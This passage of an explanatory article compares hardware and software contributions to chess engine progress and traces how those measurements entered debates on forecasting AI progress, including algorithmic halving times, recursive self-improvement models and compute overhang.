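| Stockfish | 2872 (rough estimate) | 3630 |

The total gain from the old engine on old hardware to the new engine on new hardware can be divided in two equally valid ways. The hardware adds 274 points, or 23% of the total, if it changes first, and 758 points, or 62%, if the software changes first.

New hardware alone adds 274 points and new software alone adds 457. The remaining 484 points, about 40% of the total, appear only when the new software runs on the new hardware. Any single percentage for hardware's share therefore depends on how those points are divided. Splitting them equally gives hardware 42%, but the equal split is a convention that the experiments don't determine.

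The estimated rating is the least reliable number in the table because it is for SF8, not SF13. hippke found that SF13 at 20 kNodes per move was about level with Rebel at 16 MNodes, which is 800 times as many. SF8's ladder gives only about 2500 at 20 kNodes, so SF13 may be about 190 points stronger at such speeds. Adding 190 points to the estimate reduces hardware's share to 47% when software changes first, which is still twice 23%.

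Rebel's old rating also depends partly on convention. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, SSDF lowered all its computer ratings by 100 points in 2000 because the top ones seemed too high compared with human ratings. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) lists Rebel 6 at 2308 points on the same Pentium. With that figure, the two shares become 29% and 57%.

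The same list contains a cleaner example, with all four ratings measured in one pool. Deep Fritz 8 has 2781 points on a single-core 1.2 GHz Athlon and 2900 on a quad-core 2.4 GHz Intel Q6600. Deep Rybka 3 has 3072 and 3194 on the same machines. Hardware accounts for 29% of the total gain if it changes first and 30% if it changes second. The order hardly matters here because both engines gained about 120 points from the faster machine. It matters when one engine gains much more from new hardware than the other.

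That is likely over a longer period, and Christiano's two matches show it better than percentages do. Hippke didn't run either match with Rebel on its original hardware or Stockfish at full speed, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate. On the ladder, SF8 reaches Rebel's old rating of 2415 at about 16 kNodes per move. Judging by Hippke's benchmark for the 75 MHz Pentium, a 90 MHz model would take about two seconds to search that many nodes. Rebel had three minutes, so on the old machine SF8 would need nearly 100 times less time to play at the same level.

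In the second match, Rebel is 941 Elo points behind Stockfish on a modern machine. At 70 points per doubling, closing that gap takes more than 13 doublings, or a factor of about 11,000, and diminishing returns would push it higher. These estimates are close to the 100 and 10,000 that Christiano had invented as an illustration. If they are even roughly right, software became 100 times more efficient at the task Rebel's programmer faced and another 100 times more efficient at using computers that the programmer didn't have, so the third factor is about as large as the first.

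## How the results entered the debate on AI forecasting, 2021 to 2026

Christiano expected AI systems to take over much of the research on AI, so he wanted to know what a massive research effort could achieve. People disagreed from the start about whether this could be learned from chess.

### Whether chess is evidence about AI

The reader who suspected a selection effect also argued, in the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, that problems lie on a spectrum. For some, a single paper has cut the computing power needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while for others nearly all the gains have come from hardware. On this view, chess is informative about AI only if there is some reason to think the two are close together on that spectrum.

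Christiano knew of very few breakthroughs that large on problems people already cared about. He expected research-capable AI to resemble chess, factoring or image classification more than multiplication. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several such fields, he would take that as evidence about neural networks too, and if it rarely did, he would be more sceptical. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on evidence from several fields, and Hippke's experiments cover only chess.

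The commenter who raised the objection about neural networks gave an example from Go. The program KataGo, running on one processor core and barely searching, plays at a strong amateur level that older programs couldn't reach even on large clusters. The commenter credited this to hardware, since the search methods were old. In reply, hippke said that Leela's rating rises with the logarithm of computing power, much as a classical engine's does. The reply addressed the computing power needed to run a network, but the commenter was asking about training.

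A later LessWrong review of hippke's 2020 post argued more generally that algorithmic progress implies a hardware overhang, which in chess was worth more than ten years of Moore's law. That implication holds almost by definition, but it doesn't mean the gain comes suddenly. Stockfish, for example, improved through a long series of small patches.

### The dispute over "Biological Anchors"

The chess results entered a wider debate in December 2021. The year before, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, had forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. She used the term for AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Her report is known as Biological Anchors because it starts from biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020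 methods, reduced that figure over time to allow for better algorithms, and projected when somebody could afford it. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected that old methods should then match new ones when given modestly more computing power. He reckoned that, on Cotra's assumption, the methods of 2006 should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which he thought absurd. His comparison is the same as Christiano's second match, but with Go instead of chess.

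Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose discussions with Christiano had led to the chess prize, defended the emphasis on hardware, noting that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human effort going into AI by only a few. He also credited hardware with some of the gains from software, because more computing power lets researchers run more experiments and makes some algorithms worth using. He cited the chess experiments as part of his evidence. If he is right, progress should be fairly gradual, since software can't advance far without more computing power.

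Vanessa Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computing power, or whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program with hand-written scripts, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. If they can't, a new algorithm may do things that older algorithms could not have done on any amount of hardware, and this could cause a jump in capabilities.

Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range over which more computing power helps, and steeply diminishing returns beyond it. He guessed that a new algorithm might be worth about a factor of ten within an old one's small range. The new algorithm's main advantage is its much wider range, so Xu counted most of the later gains as hardware progress that the algorithm had made usable.

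Kosoy restated this as a claim that researchers find a good algorithm soon after the computing power for it becomes available. Xu's model predicts gradual progress only if that is true. If the algorithm arrives late, after hardware has grown far beyond the old algorithm's range, there is a hardware overhang and performance improves abruptly. Kosoy also found it suspicious that one smooth relationship between computing power and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

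Charlie Steiner pointed out that modern Stockfish beats old engines on equal hardware, except on machines too old to have enough memory to load it. He agreed that software adapts to hardware, but he thought software might change the hardware needed for general AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves. That would make very sudden progress possible, though nothing in chess comes close to a factor that large.

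### Fritz, the champion of 1995

Christiano replied to Steiner with graphs from hippke that compared SF8 with the 1995 version of Fritz. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 championship using about 50 times less computing power than Fritz, and with modern hardware it could have spent far less than a thousandth as much money. Software therefore contributed 5.6 halvings and hardware at least ten. But if the goal is the playing strength of 2015, software looks far more important, because Fritz can't reach that level on any realistic amount of hardware.

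Christiano applied the results to the question of sudden AI progress. A chess project that came back in time with 20 years of software progress could have matched the leader while spending 50 times less on computing. A much richer competitor could still have outspent it, despite this large advantage, and no real project has a 20-year lead. At the same steady rate, a one-year lead would let a project match a competitor that spent about 22% more on computing. Christiano noted that the 20-year ratio would be much more extreme for Deep Blue, whose designers relied on special-purpose hardware.

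Another commenter suggested a rough formula for the shape of hippke's graph, in which the rating grows as log(log(compute)) plus time. If computing power grows exponentially, so that log(compute) is simply *t* in suitable units, then

rating = log *t* + *t*, and its rate of growth = 1/*t* + 1.

The first term, from hardware, is larger than the second, from software, only while *t* is below 1. The formula ignores constants, so it can't be used to date the point when software overtook hardware, but it shows why hardware's share depends on the period. Under Laskos's rule of thumb for Houdini, the hardware term would shrink even faster, as 1/*t*².

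### Halving times

To compare chess with Cotra's assumption, one can convert each saving into a halving time, which is the number of years divided by the base-2 logarithm of the saving. The table gives the halving times for Hippke's tests of Fritz, Rebel 6 and SF3. The third row uses the rough extrapolation from Rebel's 941-point deficit.

| Engines compared | Level of play | Saving in computing power | Years | Halving time |
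|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz and SF8 | Fritz on 1995 hardware | 50-fold | 20 | 3.5 years |
| Rebel 6 and SF13 | Rebel on a modern machine | 800-fold | about 27 | 2.8 years |
| Rebel 6 and SF13 | SF13 on a modern machine | about 11,000-fold | about 27 | 2.0 years |
| SF3 and SF13 | SF13 in fast games | 32-fold | 8 | 1.6 years |

The measured halving times fall on both sides of Cotra's two to three years. Software progress looks faster at higher levels of play, and the two rows for Rebel are the best evidence for this because they compare the same engines over the same period. SF3's short halving time may also reflect an unusually productive period, which included Stockfish's switch to a neural network.

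Hippke's chess results can't confirm Cotra's number, because hippke measured the computing power needed to play and Cotra was forecasting the computing power needed to train. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

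Chess had also influenced the forecast before hippke's experiments. According to Hernandez and Brown, a 2013 study by Katja Grace found that gains from algorithms in several fields, including chess, were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Christiano had told Cotra that Grace's results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra lengthened these estimates because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet train a transformative AI to see whether a change had helped.

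### The forecast six years later

That adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison by John Crox with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Algorithmic efficiency had grown by about 200% a year, not the 30% Cotra had assumed. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 7.6 months instead of every 2.6 years.

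Cotra's other growth estimates had held up fairly well. But because of her error about algorithmic progress and some smaller errors, she had expected effective computing power (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

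Alexander's explanation is that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. There was much more left to find at the frontier of AI.

The chess results wouldn't have given the right number either, since even SF3's halving time corresponds to only about 54% a year. But they show the same pattern. A forecaster who had seen Rebel's halving time shorten at a higher level of play would have had reason to expect faster progress on hard tasks than on AlexNet.

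### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Harder tasks usually need more computing power, so Alexander's pattern could arise because new algorithms help more at larger scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model, mostly one at a time, and could account for less than a factor of ten of this gain. When they added estimates from the literature, the total was still below 100.

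They then trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loose target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used for training in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency from the switch to transformers. A better balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain comes from improvements whose benefit depends on scale.

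The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling would change the result a lot. Still, the finding resembles Christiano's third factor, software that is better adapted to bigger computers. It also means that the rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger modern models whose efficiency advantage grows 63% a year over an LSTM but does not grow over an ordinary transformer.

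Other recent estimates leave the matter open. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the annual gain at four- or fivefold, depending on the family of models, but the uncertainty ranges run as low as 1 and as high as 10, and there was too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The gain from better models corresponds to a halving time of 3.2 years, close to the one for Fritz, but the gain from better data has no equivalent in a comparison of hand-written chess engines.

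### Whether better software can speed itself up

Christiano's interest in massive research effort leads to a further question: if AI did all the research on AI software, would progress accelerate without any new hardware? Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models this with

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^(−β) · *E*^λ,

where *A* is the efficiency of the software and *E* is research effort. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly, a larger λ means that extra effort helps more, and θ sets the overall speed. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers *c*, then *E* = *cA*, and the equation becomes

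d*A*/d*t* = θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β).

Efficiency grows faster than exponentially if the exponent on *A* is above 1, which happens when the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1.

Epoch AI's best data for estimating *r* came from Stockfish, whose developers record both the Elo gain from each update and the number of tests they run. The estimate was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, the threshold for runaway progress, so Epoch AI treated it as weak evidence against such progress. Median estimates for computer vision, linear programming and two other fields were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate.

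The model assumes that progress needs only thinking, but research also needs experiments. The Stockfish figure doesn't separate thinking from experiments, since each test of a change consists of many games and uses its own computing power. If experiments become the bottleneck, the model overstates how far AI could speed up its own development.

Scale-dependence, in which the gain from a better algorithm depends on the computing power available, could also slow progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in an appendix, where capability equals min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, with *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used for training. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100, and raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until *T* grows as well. But the paper also notes that researchers may have produced algorithms suited to large scales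 because computing power was growing. With a fixed supply, they might look for a different kind.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such a brake exists but thinks it is small. He guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training budgets change little in that time, so these measurements would include little of the gain from scaling up. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

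### Overhang in current AI

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of its training. Cotra, by then at the AI evaluation group METR, analysed the record with two colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

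This is more like a chart of the best chess engine in each year, on whatever machine it ran, than a measurement of algorithmic progress, because models also improve when companies use more computing power or better data. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw proposed an explanation involving an overhang. In this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its hardware grew. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of improvements at once and then use the spare computing power. gw offered this as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, not as an established fact. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of improvements.

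In December, Kaplan (2026) published a similar record for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it would not show an overhang in that stage.

hippke's original worry concerned another kind of overhang: the hardware that trains an AI can afterwards run a great many copies of it. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, worked this out for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Meta trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One chip can generate about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, and a copy working at a useful speed needs about 40, so the number of copies is

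(2,000 ÷ 40) × 24,000 = 1,200,000.

devrandom assumed that the same ratio would hold for a model with human-level abilities, and concluded that a million such workers would be available as soon as training finished. One reader pointed out that a model ten times larger, trained on the same data, costs ten times more both to train and to run, which leaves the number of copies unchanged. Developers usually give larger models more data, which would raise it.

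Memory limits could greatly reduce the number of copies that can run. Each copy has to store its own working context, and another reader estimated that a million copies of a very large model might need around 10 million chips, even if each context took up only 1% as much memory as the model.

It is also unclear how much a million copies could achieve together. They can share anything one of them learns, because their weights are identical, but they may also have the same blind spots. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.
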